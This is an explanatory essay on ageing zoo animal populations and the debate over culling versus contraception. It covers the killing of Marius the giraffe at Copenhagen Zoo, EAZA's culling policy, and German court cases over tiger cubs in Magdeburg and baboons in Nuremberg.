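An old population is in danger mainly if it is also small. In 2023, 79% of the North American populations and 63% of the European ones had fewer than 150 living animals. Meireles and colleagues consider populations of this size probably small, although there is no clear cut-off.

Older females conceive less often, and females that have gone years without breeding, or on contraception, may have lost their fertility. Suppose two populations of the same species each have 12 mature females. In one, all 12 are in their prime and each has a 60% chance of raising a calf in a year. In the other, three are in their prime and the other nine are old, with a 10% chance each. If the zoos let them all breed, the young population will raise about seven calves a year and the old one fewer than three. If an infection then kills eight other animals in each, the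 young population can replace them in a little over a year, but the old one needs about three years. Meanwhile, its three prime females are also ageing and more of its animals are dying of old age.

Chance does the most harm when there are few births. Two animals may not tolerate each other, a pregnancy may fail, or all of a year's calves may be male. In *Facing Truths About Population Management*, Clauss, Abraham and colleagues argue that trying to replace deaths exactly, with no surplus, makes this worse. In the earlier example, a programme that expected 12 deaths allowed 20 pairs to breed, each with a 60% chance of success. It would have more than 12 young in about 42% of years and fewer than 12 in about 40%. To be sure of never exceeding 12, a coordinator could allow only 12 pairs to breed. They would produce about seven young a year on average, about five too few to replace the deaths.

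Limits on transfers between countries, such as those that followed Brexit and the pandemic, can also keep a healthy male in one country from reaching the females in another. A large population can recover from several bad years, but a small one may not have enough fertile females left. But Marcus Clauss, the study's senior author, said in Swissinfo's *Auch Zoos haben ein Problem mit Überalterung* that the danger is not that all zoo animals will be gone in ten years.

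In *Überalterung in Zoos*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, Clauss gave chimpanzees as an example. Most of those in European zoos are on contraception, and he wondered how the few now growing up will learn to raise young if they never see others do it.

Better care may also lengthen an animal's fertile years. In *Zoo se mění v domovy zvířecích důchodců*, a report by Czech television's ČT24, Šárka Nováková of Ostrava Zoo described a critically endangered Sclater's lemur that bore and raised young at 23. One lemur does not refute an average. However, the researchers used actual births to estimate the age at which an animal becomes senior, and zoos have often prevented older animals from breeding. In species where this happened, the threshold may be too low, and some of the "seniors" may still be quite fertile.

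### A tragedy of the commons

Meireles and colleagues suggest that zoos are caught in a "tragedy of the commons". This is a situation in which each user of a shared resource does what is best for itself, and together they ruin it. The shared resource here is a population with enough young animals to sustain itself. They think the problem arises on two levels:

- A zoo that culls an animal may face protests or break the law, while every zoo that keeps the species benefits from the place it frees. Each zoo therefore prefers to prevent births.
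- A coordinator who allows a few extra births as a safety margin has to find places for the young or recommend killing them. Each coordinator therefore keeps births low, and across hundreds of programmes this adds up to an ageing trend that nobody planned.

The idea of overusing a shared resource fits the zoos better than the coordinators. A zoo that refuses to cull leaves the problem to other zoos, but a coordinator who allows too few births mainly harms their own programme some years later, which is more like putting off a problem.

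It is also untested. Meireles and colleagues know of no research on how managers make these decisions. Powell and Ardaiolo's *Survey of U.S. zoo and aquarium animal care staff attitudes* (2016) found that American keepers, managers and programme leaders generally knew about culling for population reasons, so ignorance is unlikely to be the obstacle. Faunalytics' *Do Zoos Value Animals As Individuals?* summarises interviews in which many participants struggled with the ethics of killing healthy animals. If managers avoid culling because they think it wrong, the commons is the wrong model, and an offer from other zoos to share the blame would not change their minds.

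Hoofed mammals provide some indirect support. Of all the groups, they had the smallest share of old animals and the largest share of breeding females. Males and females are born in about equal numbers, but most adults are female. Meireles and colleagues think zoos may find it more acceptable to cull surplus hoofed animals or pass them to private owners. However, they had no data on causes of death, so they cannot show that culling kept these populations younger. There may be fewer adult males simply because males die earlier.

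Their remedy is for only some zoos to cull. A coordinator and the participating zoos would agree on which of them would let their animals breed and kill the surplus, and the rest would openly support them. A year earlier, the University of Zurich had publicised a call by Clauss and others for planned culling, but this version would require less of each zoo. Zoos already differ in whether they cull. Spain bans killing for population control, while Nováková says Ostrava Zoo kills even young animals if their genes are common enough.

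Dividing the work among zoos does not reduce the number of animals that must die or leave. The formula N = B × L still applies, with L now the average time an animal occupies its place. The herd of 25 that had room for 1.25 births a year could have 2.5 only if its animals died or left after ten years on average instead of 20. If no other zoo or owner can take the animals, each additional birth a year requires at least one additional killing a year. The zoos that agreed to do the killing would attract most of the protest, and the arrangement would last only if the other zoos defended them in public.

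### How critics and the public have responded

Eight of the nine researchers work for zoos or have close ties to them, and Zurich and Copenhagen zoos supported Meireles's work. These ties matter more in judging the recommendation, because zoos that want to cull benefit from evidence that conservation requires it. They are no reason to doubt the counts, and other scientists can apply to Species360 for the raw data.

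Inmaculada Álvarez-Manzaneda Salcedo, an ecologist at the University of Granada, told Science Media Centre Spain that the evidence was strong, but that the projections rest on theoretical scenarios and leave out causes of death, genetics and each zoo's actual capacity. Meireles and colleagues had no capacity figures, so they took the end of growth in most populations as a sign that zoos are full. But a population can also stop growing because its animals breed badly or because zoos have given its places to another species.

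Most of the objections have come through the news media. Blick's *Wegen Artenschutz*, a report on Bern's animal park, cites the study. The park's vet, Stefan Hoby, expects to kill older animals more often. Tobias Sennhauser, a city councillor and spokesman for the group Tier im Fokus, objected that animals should not be treated as interchangeable objects. The animals Hoby described were ill or unlikely to survive the next winter, so killing them was closer to ordinary euthanasia than to what the researchers defend, which is killing healthy animals.

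In *Wie Menschen Zoo- und andere Tiere nutzen*, Clauss and Meireles answer journalists who asked if they also wanted to put old people to sleep. They say they do not, but that they do not want to castrate teenagers either. They think people judge zoo animals as if they were pets, whose owners care for one animal for life and see nothing wrong in neutering it. Zoos, however, need populations that renew themselves, and the public already accepts the killing of young, healthy farm animals. Seeing zoo animals as pets explains why people accept contraception more easily than culling, but the comparison with farm animals will not persuade someone who also objects to killing those.

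### Space, species and slower breeding

Clauss told the German news agency dpa that culling would probably be unnecessary if he could keep building enclosures. Nautilus' *Your Favorite Zoo Animals Are Getting Old* (2026) proposed only more space, or a different use of it, and did not mention culling. New enclosures let a population breed faster only until it has filled them. The lasting benefit is a larger population, which can breed in waves, with many births in some years and few in others. A small population could die out between waves.

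Zoos can also enlarge some populations by giving up others. *Taking stock* (Crooks, 2026) found that British zoos hold more than twice as many animals of globally non-threatened species as of threatened ones. There seems to be plenty of room to reallocate, though the count includes fish, whose tanks cannot house large mammals. *Königspinguine, Pfau und Co* (Helfenberger, 2026) reports that Zurich Zoo, which employs one of the study's co-authors, plans to replace some popular species with threatened relatives over the next few years and to give up its king penguins. Meireles and colleagues expect that the public will hardly notice such phase-outs. They worry that zoos will abandon one species after another while more become threatened in the wild, and that the changes will take too long to help in the next decade.

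Passing animals to private owners is more accepted in North America than in Europe, where zoos worry about the animals' care and about losing track of them. Too few species are suited to release into the wild for it to absorb a steady surplus.

The remaining option is to breed later and less often. In some species, a female can have her first young later, or wait longer between births, without losing her fertility, and a truly reversible contraceptive would make this easier. In *The Role of Management Euthanasia in Population Sustainability and Animal Welfare*, Powell cites emerging evidence that AZA populations could be healthier with more regular breeding, and wants zoos to have as many tools as possible, possibly including culling. Meireles and colleagues also see a place for spaced births and reversible contraception alongside culling, but oppose letting today's populations decline in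 the hope of better non-lethal methods later.

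## Marius the giraffe and the policy of breeding and culling

Copenhagen Zoo already breeds and culls animals, as Meireles and colleagues want some zoos to do. The practice became widely known outside Denmark in February 2014, when the zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius.

### The death of Marius

Marius was born at the zoo in February 2012, so he was two years old when he died. Smith (2014), in *Giraffe Killing at Copenhagen Zoo Sparks Global Outrage*, and several other journalists gave his age as 18 months, which is about six months too young. His name was unofficial. Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, said in NPR's *Copenhagen Zoo's Scientific Director Defends Killing Giraffe* that it had spread from the keepers to the press. The zoo avoids giving its animals official names because it does not want people to think of them as pets.

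In a zoo, a breeding group of giraffes consists of one bull and several females. Jörg Jebram, who ran EAZA's giraffe programme, said in Associated Press' *Questions and answers about giraffe breeding* that daughters eventually have to leave so that they do not mate with their father. Sons have to leave at around 18 to 24 months, before they and the adult bull start to fight. The sons usually move to a zoo with a bachelor group, since bulls live together peacefully when there are no females.

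By 2014, it had become harder to find places for young male giraffes. EAZA's zoos had once been keen to get any giraffe, but they had since bred enough of some subspecies, and Marius did not belong to a rare one. Jebram found no acceptable opening in a bachelor group. Marius could in theory have gone to a group of females that lacked a bull, but experts prefer a larger, more mature male for that. Jebram believed that European zoos had killed two other young bulls since 2012. Copenhagen Zoo had not done this before. It had bred 36 male and 33 female giraffes over the years and had always found places for the males, according to Lesley Dickie, EAZA's executive director at the time, in DW's *Giraffe killing defended* (2014).

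The programme found that Marius's genes were well represented, meaning his mean kinship was high. Holst wrote that the programme had "agreed" to the killing. The zoo's spokesman went further, telling reporters that EAZA had recommended it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Copenhagen Zoo kills healthy giraffe, sparking controversy*.

Once the plan became public, wildlife parks in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands offered to take Marius, and a private individual offered €500,000 for him. The zoo refused every offer. More than 27,000 people signed an online petition to delay killing him until he had a new home.

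On Sunday 9 February, Marius ate some rye bread, his favourite food, and then zoo staff killed him with a bolt gun, which slaughterhouses use on cattle. They used it because a lethal injection would have contaminated the meat. Staff then spent three hours dissecting the body in front of a large crowd that included children. The zoo had dissected animals in public for many years, and it let parents decide whether their children should watch. About 7,000 people visited that day. The zoo's lions ate much of the carcass, and researchers kept part of it.

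Staff received death threats, and more than 30,000 people signed a second petition calling for Holst's dismissal. Smith contrasts this with the mild reaction when Longleat Safari Park in Britain killed six healthy lions on the same day.

### Holst's reasons

The zoo first explained the killing as a way to prevent inbreeding. Holst said the programme allowed only unrelated giraffes to breed, and Dickie warned that an inbred population can develop diseases and malformations and might eventually collapse. The risk of inbreeding is a good reason not to let Marius father calves, but it does not explain why he had to die, because a bull that is castrated or lives only with other bulls cannot breed.

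Holst rejected castration because a castrated Marius would still have taken up space, possibly for another 20 years, that could have gone to a giraffe with rarer genes. The case for killing him therefore depends on whether he could have been housed elsewhere.

Yorkshire Wildlife Park, near Doncaster in England, offered to take Marius if the European studbook keeper agreed. According to its statement in The Week's *Did Copenhagen Zoo have to kill Marius the giraffe?*, the park had four males in a giraffe house built in 2012 and room for a fifth. One of the four, Palle, had come from Copenhagen in September 2012.

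Holst told NPR that the zoo had received two offers from zoos outside its breeding programme, which might have lower ethical standards. He said Marius could have ended up in a circus or spent the next 20 years suffering in a poor zoo. That worry was reasonable for the private buyer, but it is hard to apply to a park that had taken one of Copenhagen's own giraffes 17 months earlier.

A better argument against the Yorkshire offer is that a free place in a bachelor group is useful to the whole programme. If Marius had taken it, the group would have been full for the next young bull, who might have had rarer genes. But this shows only that some bull will be left without a place later if European zoos keep breeding too many, not that the zoo had to kill Marius while the place was empty. Someone who thinks a giraffe loses nothing by dying painlessly will see no reason to wait, while someone who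 thinks it loses 20 good years will want to use every free place first.

EAZA also did not let its members sell programme animals. The zoo's spokesman said that EAZA zoos "govern" their animals but do not own them, and Jebram feared that a new owner might sell Marius or his offspring to a circus. In *Controversial Copenhagen Zoo Official* (Dell'Amore 2014), Holst speaks of responsibility for an animal "from A to Z". EAZA's current manual is less strict and lets members send animals to non-members if they first verify that the new keeper has suitable facilities and skilled staff. It rules out circuses and canned hunting, in which customers shoot captive animals. A zoo can therefore inspect a place before refusing to send an animal there, although an inspection does not bind whoever owns the animal ten years later.

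Holst also defended the decision to let Marius's parents breed, saying that contraceptives had unwanted side effects on giraffes' internal organs and that caring for young was an important part of their natural behaviour. Jebram added that castration and contraception had until recently required sedation, and that a sedated giraffe can break its neck when it falls. But he said vets could by then inject females with a contraceptive from a distance. The worst recorded damage from contraceptives is in carnivores, so Holst's point about organs is weaker for giraffes than it would be for lions. His argument about parental care is better supported, but it only justifies letting each female raise a calf from time to time, without showing how often.

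Critics thought the zoo had other reasons for breeding. An opinion writer in National Geographic (2014) asked why it bred reticulated giraffes, which were not then endangered, and why it had let Marius's parents mate, and noted that the zoo celebrated births on its Facebook page. Animal Rights Sweden said that baby animals attract visitors and become less interesting as they grow up. Zoos also have a practical reason to breed more animals than they need, since, as Dell'Amore notes, nobody can predict how many females will conceive and raise healthy young. Both explanations may be true, but a zoo that cared only about the appeal of baby animals would have had little reason to kill Marius so publicly.

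Holst thought secrecy was the worse fault. He said many zoos, especially in the United States, tell a "Disney story" in which animals are born and never die, and some do not dare to feed carcasses to their carnivores in public. He also compared culling to death in the wild, where only one lion cub in four reaches adulthood. The comparison supports showing visitors that animals die, but it is less useful for deciding whether to kill a particular giraffe, because nobody chooses which wild cubs die, whereas the zoo chose to kill Marius when it had alternatives.

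For comparison, Dickie said that Copenhagen's parks were killing about 700 deer at the time without attracting any public interest, and that slaughterhouses kill tens of millions of cattle a year with bolt guns. Marc Bekoff, an ecologist at the University of Colorado, objected to the word "euthanasia", which he reserves for ending an animal's suffering. He called the Copenhagen killings "zoothanasia", the disposal of animals that a zoo no longer needs.

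### The four lions

In March 2014, six weeks after Marius's death, Copenhagen Zoo killed a 16-year-old male lion, a 14-year-old lioness and two young lions. It wanted to bring in a new male from Denmark's Givskud Zoo. *Copenhagen Zoo Kills 4 Lions After Controversial Giraffe Death* (Dell'Amore, 2014) reports that the pride included two young females from a 2012 litter, and that the zoo feared their father, the old male, would mate with them. The zoo considered the old lioness unable to raise another litter without complications. It expected other lions to kill the two youngest because they could not yet defend themselves.

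Genes played a smaller part here than in the case of Marius. The zoo wanted to copy the turnover of a wild pride, in which a new male takes over and often kills the cubs. But the cubs were in danger only because the zoo was about to bring in a new male. It could have kept the father away from his daughters, or put the daughters on contraception, and postponed the change until the cubs were older. Separation would have required a second enclosure. Contraception for a year or two carries some risk, since lionesses can take years to recover from deslorelin. The zoo therefore had practical reasons to act that spring, but it did not have to.

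Within days, 49,000 people had signed a petition against the zoo's killing of healthy animals. EAZA regretted the deaths, said the zoo had broken none of its codes of conduct, and recognised the zoo's right to cull.

### EAZA's rules on culling

After the Marius affair, EAZA set up a committee on communication and revised its culling policy, according to *Individuals Matter*, a review of ethical dilemmas in zoos. EAZA's council approved the current policy, the *Position Statement on Management Euthanasia/Culling*, on 26 April 2023. The June 2026 manual reprints it as Appendix 25, changing "Regional Collection Plans" to "Regional Species Plans". Appendix 26 adds the scientific case for culling, and Appendix 27 gives vets practical guidance.

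EAZA defines culling as the humane killing of animals in human care for non-medical reasons by qualified staff. It treats killing as routine when an animal poses a serious and unavoidable threat to people, for instance after an escape. In other cases, it considers that culling "may be appropriate" if

- the only alternative is a permanent move to a place that cannot ensure the animal's welfare and that nobody can improve soon,
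- the animal disrupts its social group to an unreasonable degree, or
- the presence of one or more animals puts the population's numbers or genetic health at risk.

Elsewhere in the statement, EAZA accepts culling offspring so that their parents can breed and rear young. It also says zoos should always consider culling in preference to keeping an animal in conditions that compromise its welfare.

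These conditions are broad, since a maturing male disrupts many social groups by growing up. Marius probably would not have met any of them if the zoo had accepted a place in Yorkshire. He would have left the herd before he could disrupt it, the park had a modern giraffe house, and one more bull in a bachelor group would have posed little threat to Europe's giraffes. But the statement also gives housing priority to animals that can help the breeding programme, which Marius could not do.

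The zoo that holds an animal makes the final decision on whether to cull it and bears sole responsibility. Before the zoo culls an animal in a breeding programme, the programme's coordinator should confirm in writing that losing the animal would not harm the programme's genetic and demographic goals. The coordinator cannot order or forbid a cull. So if the rules were similar in 2014, EAZA could at most have advised Copenhagen Zoo to kill Marius.

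EAZA does not require its members to cull, but it holds each one fully responsible for decisions that damage the wider population. Zoos in countries that forbid culling must breed only as the coordinator recommends. They must also care well for any surplus animals until they find them a permanent home, without using space that should go to priority animals. A full zoo may be unable to do both, because an animal it can neither legally kill nor place elsewhere will take up space for the rest of its life.

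EAZA members also have to explain culling to the press and public when asked, even if they never cull animals themselves. If a cull is likely to provoke a strong reaction, the zoo or coordinator should inform EAZA's office.

#### The scientific case in the manual

EAZA's main argument in Appendix 26 is that a zoo can choose better after the young are born than before. If a zoo wants two young females from a species that bears one calf at a time, and allows only two births, it has one chance in four of getting them. With five births, its chance of at least two females rises to 81%. It can then keep the two females whose genes and health suit the programme best, though it may have to kill the other three calves. A zoo that relies on contraception must decide before it knows the sex, health or number of the young.

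Regular breeding also lets a population recover faster after an epidemic or a fire. The females are already fertile and experienced, and the zoo can keep young that it would otherwise have culled. A programme that has suppressed breeding must first wait for the contraceptives to wear off, introduce pairs to each other and get through a pregnancy. Culling is already common practice for many fish, amphibians and invertebrates, whose keepers would run out of space if they bred them without culling.

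EAZA gives no examples of programmes that became healthier by switching from contraception to culling. Its argument rests on population arithmetic, which is sound, and on the harm caused by long breaks from breeding, which varies between species.

#### How vets kill the animals and use the carcasses

In Appendix 27, EAZA advises vets to consider the animals left behind and to time a cull for a stage when the young would naturally leave, such as when they disperse from the family group. Marius was about that age when the zoo killed him.

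If the zoo intends to feed the carcass to other animals, EAZA prefers physical methods such as gunshot, a bolt gun followed by bleeding, or, for small animals, breaking the neck. Vets may first anaesthetise the animal with gas. They must never use high doses of barbiturates, the usual drugs for euthanasia, because the drugs stay in the meat.

EAZA acknowledges that nobody has studied whether meat from animals injected with anaesthetics is safe to feed to other animals, but reports from practical experience that the residues do no apparent harm. It suggests discarding the liver and a patch of 10 to 20 centimetres around the injection site. It also advises removing the organs before giving a deer-sized carcass to a group of lions, because one lion might fill up on the liver and kidneys alone. EU law places dead zoo animals in Category 1, its strictest class of animal by-products, but national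 authorities may allow zoos to feed them to other zoo animals. EAZA also asks zoos to carry out a post-mortem examination of each culled animal and preserve tissue for research.

#### Whether "lack of life" is neutral

The statement allows conservation goals to take precedence over "the right to life of specific individual animals" under certain conditions. It adds that "modern welfare science regards lack of life as a neutral position". These two claims are in some tension, because a right to life would have little to protect if death were neutral for the animal in every respect.

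In Appendix 26, EAZA goes further and claims that death is not a welfare issue. Yet one of the two articles it cites in support is J. W. Yeates's *Death is a welfare issue*. The claim is plausible in a narrow sense, since a dead animal neither suffers nor enjoys anything, and vets can measure welfare only in living animals. But it leaves open whether an animal is worse off for losing good years it would otherwise have had.

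### The case for culling instead of contraception

*Zoos must embrace animal death for education and conservation* (Clauss, Roller et al., 2025), a four-page opinion article in PNAS, is the best-known recent defence of breed and cull. Its twelve authors include Dag Encke, the director of Nuremberg's zoo, which culled healthy baboons later that year, and Mads Bertelsen, a vet at Copenhagen Zoo. They know how culling works in practice but also have an interest in defending it.

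According to the University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos*, contraception leaves zoos full of ageing animals, and staff lose experience in caring for young. Co-author Andrew Abraham warns of zoos with "a collection of geriatric animals" and vets occupied with palliative care. Clauss and colleagues conclude that zoos should let animals reproduce and cull the surplus in a planned and respectful way.

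The later study of 774 populations found widespread ageing, which supports the first half of this argument. The second half depends on how many animals zoos would have to kill. If each of the ten females in the 25-place herd described earlier has a calf every four years, there are 2.5 births a year. If the calves that are kept live 20 years and the others are culled at two, like Marius, the herd has room to keep about 1.1 calves a year and the zoo has to cull about 1.4. If the females breed every second year instead, there are five births a year, and the zoo can keep only about 0.8 and has to cull 4.2, or five calves in six. Young animals take up space while they grow, so more births leave fewer places for animals that will live out their lives. Breeding every four years would give most of the benefits with a third as many culls.

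Clauss and colleagues also count the meat as an advantage. One German zoo gets up to 30% of the meat for its carnivores from its own animals, which reduces its need for commercial slaughter and its carbon footprint. These reductions are probably smaller than the percentage suggests, because the zoo has to feed a young animal for months or years before it becomes food. The meat is a weak reason to breed more animals, although it is sensible to use carcasses the zoo already has.

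The educational argument starts from the 700 million visits that zoos receive each year. Abraham believes that zoos mislead people about life in the wild when they keep death out of sight. However, a zoo can correct this without killing a healthy animal. It can dissect animals that died of old age or feed whole carcasses to carnivores in public, although only culling teaches visitors why zoos cull.

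In their 2026 letter, Clauss and Meireles argue that people underrate reproduction. They write that nobody would permanently chain up a pet, sedate it or amputate its legs because it moved around too much, but owners routinely remove a pet's ovaries or testicles because it wants to breed more than they would like. They do not accuse owners of inconsistency, and think people are right to judge an animal's life in the context in which they keep it.

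The comparison makes neutering look more serious than most owners think. But death takes away mating and movement, along with everything else an animal does. To justify culling, Clauss and Meireles also need to claim that the benefits to the parents and to the population outweigh the loss to the offspring. In the title of their *Reply to Ferraro et al*, Clauss, Roller and colleagues (2025) describe the choice as one of "inevitable trade-offs between individual longevity and population sustainability". The trade-off is inevitable if the number of places is fixed, but zoos can make more room for one species by giving up another. Keulartz cites a 2011 study in which only 15% of the land vertebrates in captivity belonged to threatened species, so zoos could in principle give many places to other species.

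### Europe and North America

Two days after news of Marius's death spread, the American zoo association, AZA, distanced itself from the killing. *Zoo Associations Respond to Outcry Over Giraffe Killing*, in Associations Now, reports that AZA praised Copenhagen's conservation work but listed its own methods as breeding recommendations, cooperative planning of space, and advice from its contraception and population centres. In another statement that February, AZA said that such incidents "do not happen at AZA-accredited zoos and aquariums". By June, its spokesman Rob Vernon was making a weaker claim, that killing healthy animals was less common in the United States than in Europe.

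According to *Individuals Matter*, both AZA and EAZA recognise euthanasia as a method of population management. EAZA lists a 1983 paper on a plan for Siberian tigers under AZA's Species Survival Plan among the early contributions to the culling debate. The difference is mainly in what zoos do and say publicly. American zoos rely heavily on contraception and seldom defend culling in public, while EAZA calls culling an "important and accepted tool" and expects even members who never use it to be able to explain it.

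European practice also varies widely. Popular Science's *Wild Contraception* says the European method favours culling over contraception, which is true of Copenhagen, but some European countries forbid culling, and most chimpanzees in European zoos are on contraception. If European zoos generally let animals breed and culled the surplus, ageing populations should be less common there than in North America. In fact, populations with a rising share of old animals were more common in Europe, so its zoos evidently cull too little, or in too few species, to prevent ageing.

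### How many animals zoos kill

European zoos kill between 3,000 and 5,000 animals a year for population reasons, according to a 2020 Le Monde article cited in *Individuals Matter*. The estimate comes from Dickie, who gave it to the BBC in February 2014, shortly after Marius's death.

The estimate was an informed guess by someone who knew the zoos well, but nobody had counted. It works out to roughly 9 to 14 animals culled a year at each of the nearly 350 zoos that were then EAZA members. In The Copenhagen Post's *Public outcry as Copenhagen Zoo destroys young giraffe* (2014), Holst put Copenhagen's number at 20 to 30 a year, about twice that average. The tabloid Ekstra Bladet reported that these had included bears, tigers and zebras.

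The estimate also gives no breakdown by species. It probably leaves out most fish, amphibians and invertebrates, because a few large clutches could exceed the whole total. Dickie told DW that culling was rare and most euthanasia was for health reasons. That could be true of giraffes but not of antelopes or rodents, and we can't tell from the total alone.

A better figure would not be hard to produce, because zoos already record deaths and EAZA asks them to send the post-mortem results of culled animals to the programme coordinator. But EAZA's statement does not require zoos, or EAZA itself, to publish the number of animals culled. This is an odd gap, since EAZA asks zoos to be open about culling. Without published counts, it is impossible to tell whether the numbers have risen since 2014.

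### What staff and the public think

Powell and Ardaiolo found that American zoo staff generally know about culling, but many participants in the interviews that Faunalytics summarises struggled with the idea, and zoo staff would have to do the killing. EAZA accepts that its members differ in their "comfort" with culling, which is one reason it leaves the decision to them.

There is much less evidence on the general public's views. The University of Zurich says public opinion is more balanced than the media suggest, but gives no figures. Dickie told DW that Danes broadly accepted public dissections, which does not mean that they accepted the killing. Journalists mostly quote petition signatures, 27,000 to save Marius and 49,000 after the lions died. People anywhere could sign, and those who did not object had no petition to sign. The zoo's 7,000 visitors on the day of the dissection are no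 better as a sample, since many had presumably come for an ordinary visit.

A representative survey would need questions about particular cases, because reactions depend on the animal and the circumstances. Few people protested about Copenhagen's deer or Longleaf's lions. It should also have people choose between culling and alternatives such as contraception, fewer species or larger enclosures. A petition doesn't show whether someone who opposes killing a giraffe would still prefer that to closing the giraffe house.

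## German law on killing healthy zoo animals: Magdeburg and Nuremberg

Copenhagen Zoo had to defend killing Marius only to the public, but in Germany killing a healthy zoo animal can be a crime. In 2010, a Magdeburg court convicted the director of the city's zoo and three of his staff of this, and prosecutors in Nuremberg have been investigating a larger case since the summer of 2025.

### The reasonable-ground test

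Section 17 of the German Animal Welfare Act makes it a crime to kill a vertebrate without a "reasonable ground" (*vernünftiger Grund*). The Act's stated purpose is to protect animals' lives as well as their wellbeing, so a painless killing can still be illegal. German law therefore conflicts with EAZA's view that lack of life is neutral.

The Act does not define a reasonable ground. Rhein-Zeitung's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026) lists the usual ones: slaughtering farm animals, hunting, fishing, controlling animal diseases and ending an animal's suffering. Lack of space in a zoo is not among them. According to the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the Federal Nature Conservation Act mentions killing zoo animals only in connection with closing zoos that break the rules on keeping them. Defenders of culling infer from this that lawmakers accept killing when no proper home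 exists. But lawmakers may equally have meant to allow it only when a zoo closes.

According to *Einführung in das Tierschutzrecht*, an introduction to animal protection law, a reasonable ground works as a justification, and the court must establish in each case that the act was unlawful. Where no specific rule applies, the court balances ethical principles against scientific and economic needs. In the zoo cases, the dispute has mostly been about whether something milder than killing would have worked.

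Lawyers disagree sharply about whose standard decides what is reasonable, though most tie it to society's prevailing moral ideas, according to Cirsovius (2022). On that view, opinion polls are legally relevant. In INSA's *Befragung in Deutschland* (2025), a poll of 2,008 adults, 69% thought it wrong or rather wrong that Nuremberg's zoo had killed twelve healthy baboons for lack of space, and 15% thought it right or rather right. But the animal rights group PETA commissioned the poll, and the question did not mention that the zoo had earlier tried contraception and rehoming. In older surveys of visitors to the zoos in Innsbruck, Leipzig and Nuremberg, more than half accepted killing surplus animals, especially as part of breeding a threatened species. Zoo visitors may not represent the general public, so these surveys don't settle what society thinks either.

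Few countries have such a test. Austria does, but Swiss law forbids only wanton killing, and most other European states do not regulate whether an owner may kill an animal. Denmark's animal welfare law requires people to kill animals as quickly and painlessly as possible, but does not require a reason for the killing. A Danish court would therefore have had no cause to ask whether Marius could have gone to Yorkshire, which would probably have been the central question in a German trial.

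### Three tiger cubs in Magdeburg

Magdeburg's zoo had bought a pair of tigers to breed Siberian tigers for the European programme. According to Animal People's *German zoo staff convicted of cruelty for killing hybrid tigers* (2010), the zoo learned in February 2008, when the female was already pregnant, that the male had Sumatran genes. The programme's coordinator excluded him at once to keep the two subspecies separate.

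Before the birth, the director, Kai Perret, and three colleagues signed a statement explaining why they would kill the cubs. They wrote that the cubs would be useless for conservation breeding, that Magdeburg could not house them permanently, and that other suitable zoos would very probably refuse them because they needed their space for purebred tigers. The staff therefore could not guarantee the cubs a life without suffering. They considered an abortion but thought it too risky for the mother. They also argued that first-time mothers often lose their litters in the wild, so the loss would not harm her. In May 2008, the staff killed the three cubs just after birth.

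The case came to trial at Magdeburg's local court on 17 June 2010. The lawyer Josef Fassl observed the trial for an animal-law association and described it in *Bericht zum Ablauf des Strafverfahrens vor dem AG Magdeburg* (2010). Perret said a new enclosure would have been expensive and slow to build. The existing one was approved for the parents and their offspring, but would have become a problem once the cubs matured, after about one or two years. Perret's lawyer accused the court of a double standard, arguing that Germans kill millions of animals and that experts even recommend killing wolf-dog hybrids.

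The court found all four guilty but issued only a warning. Each had to pay money to a charity and would be fined 90 daily rates for another offence within two years. The Local's *Court convicts Magdeburg Zoo workers for killing tiger cubs* (2010) reported the director's fine as €8,100, or €90 a day. The judge explained that he expected the defendants to see that they had been wrong. Fassl thought the sentence too mild because the defendants had insisted in court that they would do the same again.

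Three of the four appealed. Zoo News Digest's *If The Law Is Wrong Then It Is Time To Change It* (2010), a blog post that sided with the zoo, reported in December that a court had rejected an appeal. On 28 June 2011 the Higher Regional Court in Naumburg upheld the conviction. The judges held that protecting species and biological diversity did not require the cubs' deaths, and that at worst the zoo would have had to sterilise animals unsuitable for breeding when the time came.

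This answers the argument about genetic value. If a tiger's genes are unwanted, the zoo has a reason to stop the tiger from breeding, which it can do without killing the animal. The staff's other argument, about space, was more serious, but by Perret's own account the cubs could have stayed with their parents for a year or more. The zoo could have spent that time looking for another home for them. Instead, the staff predicted that nobody would take them.

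Zoo associations sided with the defendants. Zoo News Digest's *The Magdeburg Zoo Tiger Incident* (2010) reprinted letters of support from the World Association of Zoos and Aquariums (WAZA) and the Species Survival Commission of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Perret, the convicted director, said he had followed the guidelines of EAZA, WAZA and the German zoo directors. These associations hold that breeding a threatened species always produces some surplus and that zoos may kill as a last resort. Perret and his supporters also complained that the courts had protected the lives of individual animals even where survival might mean suffering, while letting farmers kill animals without asking whether people could eat something else.

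The complaint about farm animals does expose an inconsistency, but protecting farm animals better could also remove it. The complaint about suffering fits the Magdeburg case poorly, because the cubs were not in distress and nobody had established that they would be. The associations' guidelines did not help the defendants much either, because if killing is a last resort, staff have to try the other options first.

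### The baboons at Nuremberg's zoo

Nuremberg's zoo, Tiergarten Nürnberg, has kept Guinea baboons since 1942 and is the only German zoo that keeps them. According to the zoo's *Baboon Population Management* (2025), ten EAZA zoos hold 278 of them. The zoo enlarged the baboon enclosure in 2009 and says it is designed for 25 adults and their young. By July 2025, the group had grown to 43.

The dossier Tiergarten Nürnberg (2025) published that month lets readers check the capacity figure. Under the German government's minimum standards, the first five adult baboons need 40 square metres of floor indoors and each further animal needs three. Nuremberg's two indoor rooms measure about 94 square metres together, enough for

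5 + (94 − 40) / 3 = 23 adults.

The 38 adults in the group needed 139 square metres indoors, 45 more than the zoo had. The outdoor area of 310 square metres would be enough for 95 adults by the same calculation, so the zoo was short of winter quarters.

The zoo refused to enlarge the enclosure because, it said, a group like this can double every six years and would soon fill any extension. Another 100 square metres indoors would have raised the capacity to about 56 adults, and at that rate 38 adults would have become 56 in a little over three years. The zoo estimated that a building for up to 400 baboons, enough for 50 years, would cost €25–30 million and take six to eight years to build. It preferred to spend its money on space for gorillas, tapirs and harpy eagles.

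In 2013, 2014 and 2018, vets gave female Guinea baboons the human contraceptive implant Implanon so that they could take turns breeding. Most of the treated females became permanently infertile, and only three in the group could still have young. The zoo then gave up contraception. It did not want to sterilise the whole group because it considered courtship, birth and rearing essential to the animals' social life, and because EAZA wants to expand its population of the species.

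It did place 16 baboons, five in Paris in 2014 and 11 in China in 2016. After that, nothing worked out:

- The German Primate Center dropped a plan to take up to 15 in 2017, and a transfer to China failed because of import restrictions during the pandemic.
- From August 2020, staff listed 24 baboons as available on a database open to more than 1,300 institutions, and they later approached animal brokers and a large Dutch rescue centre.
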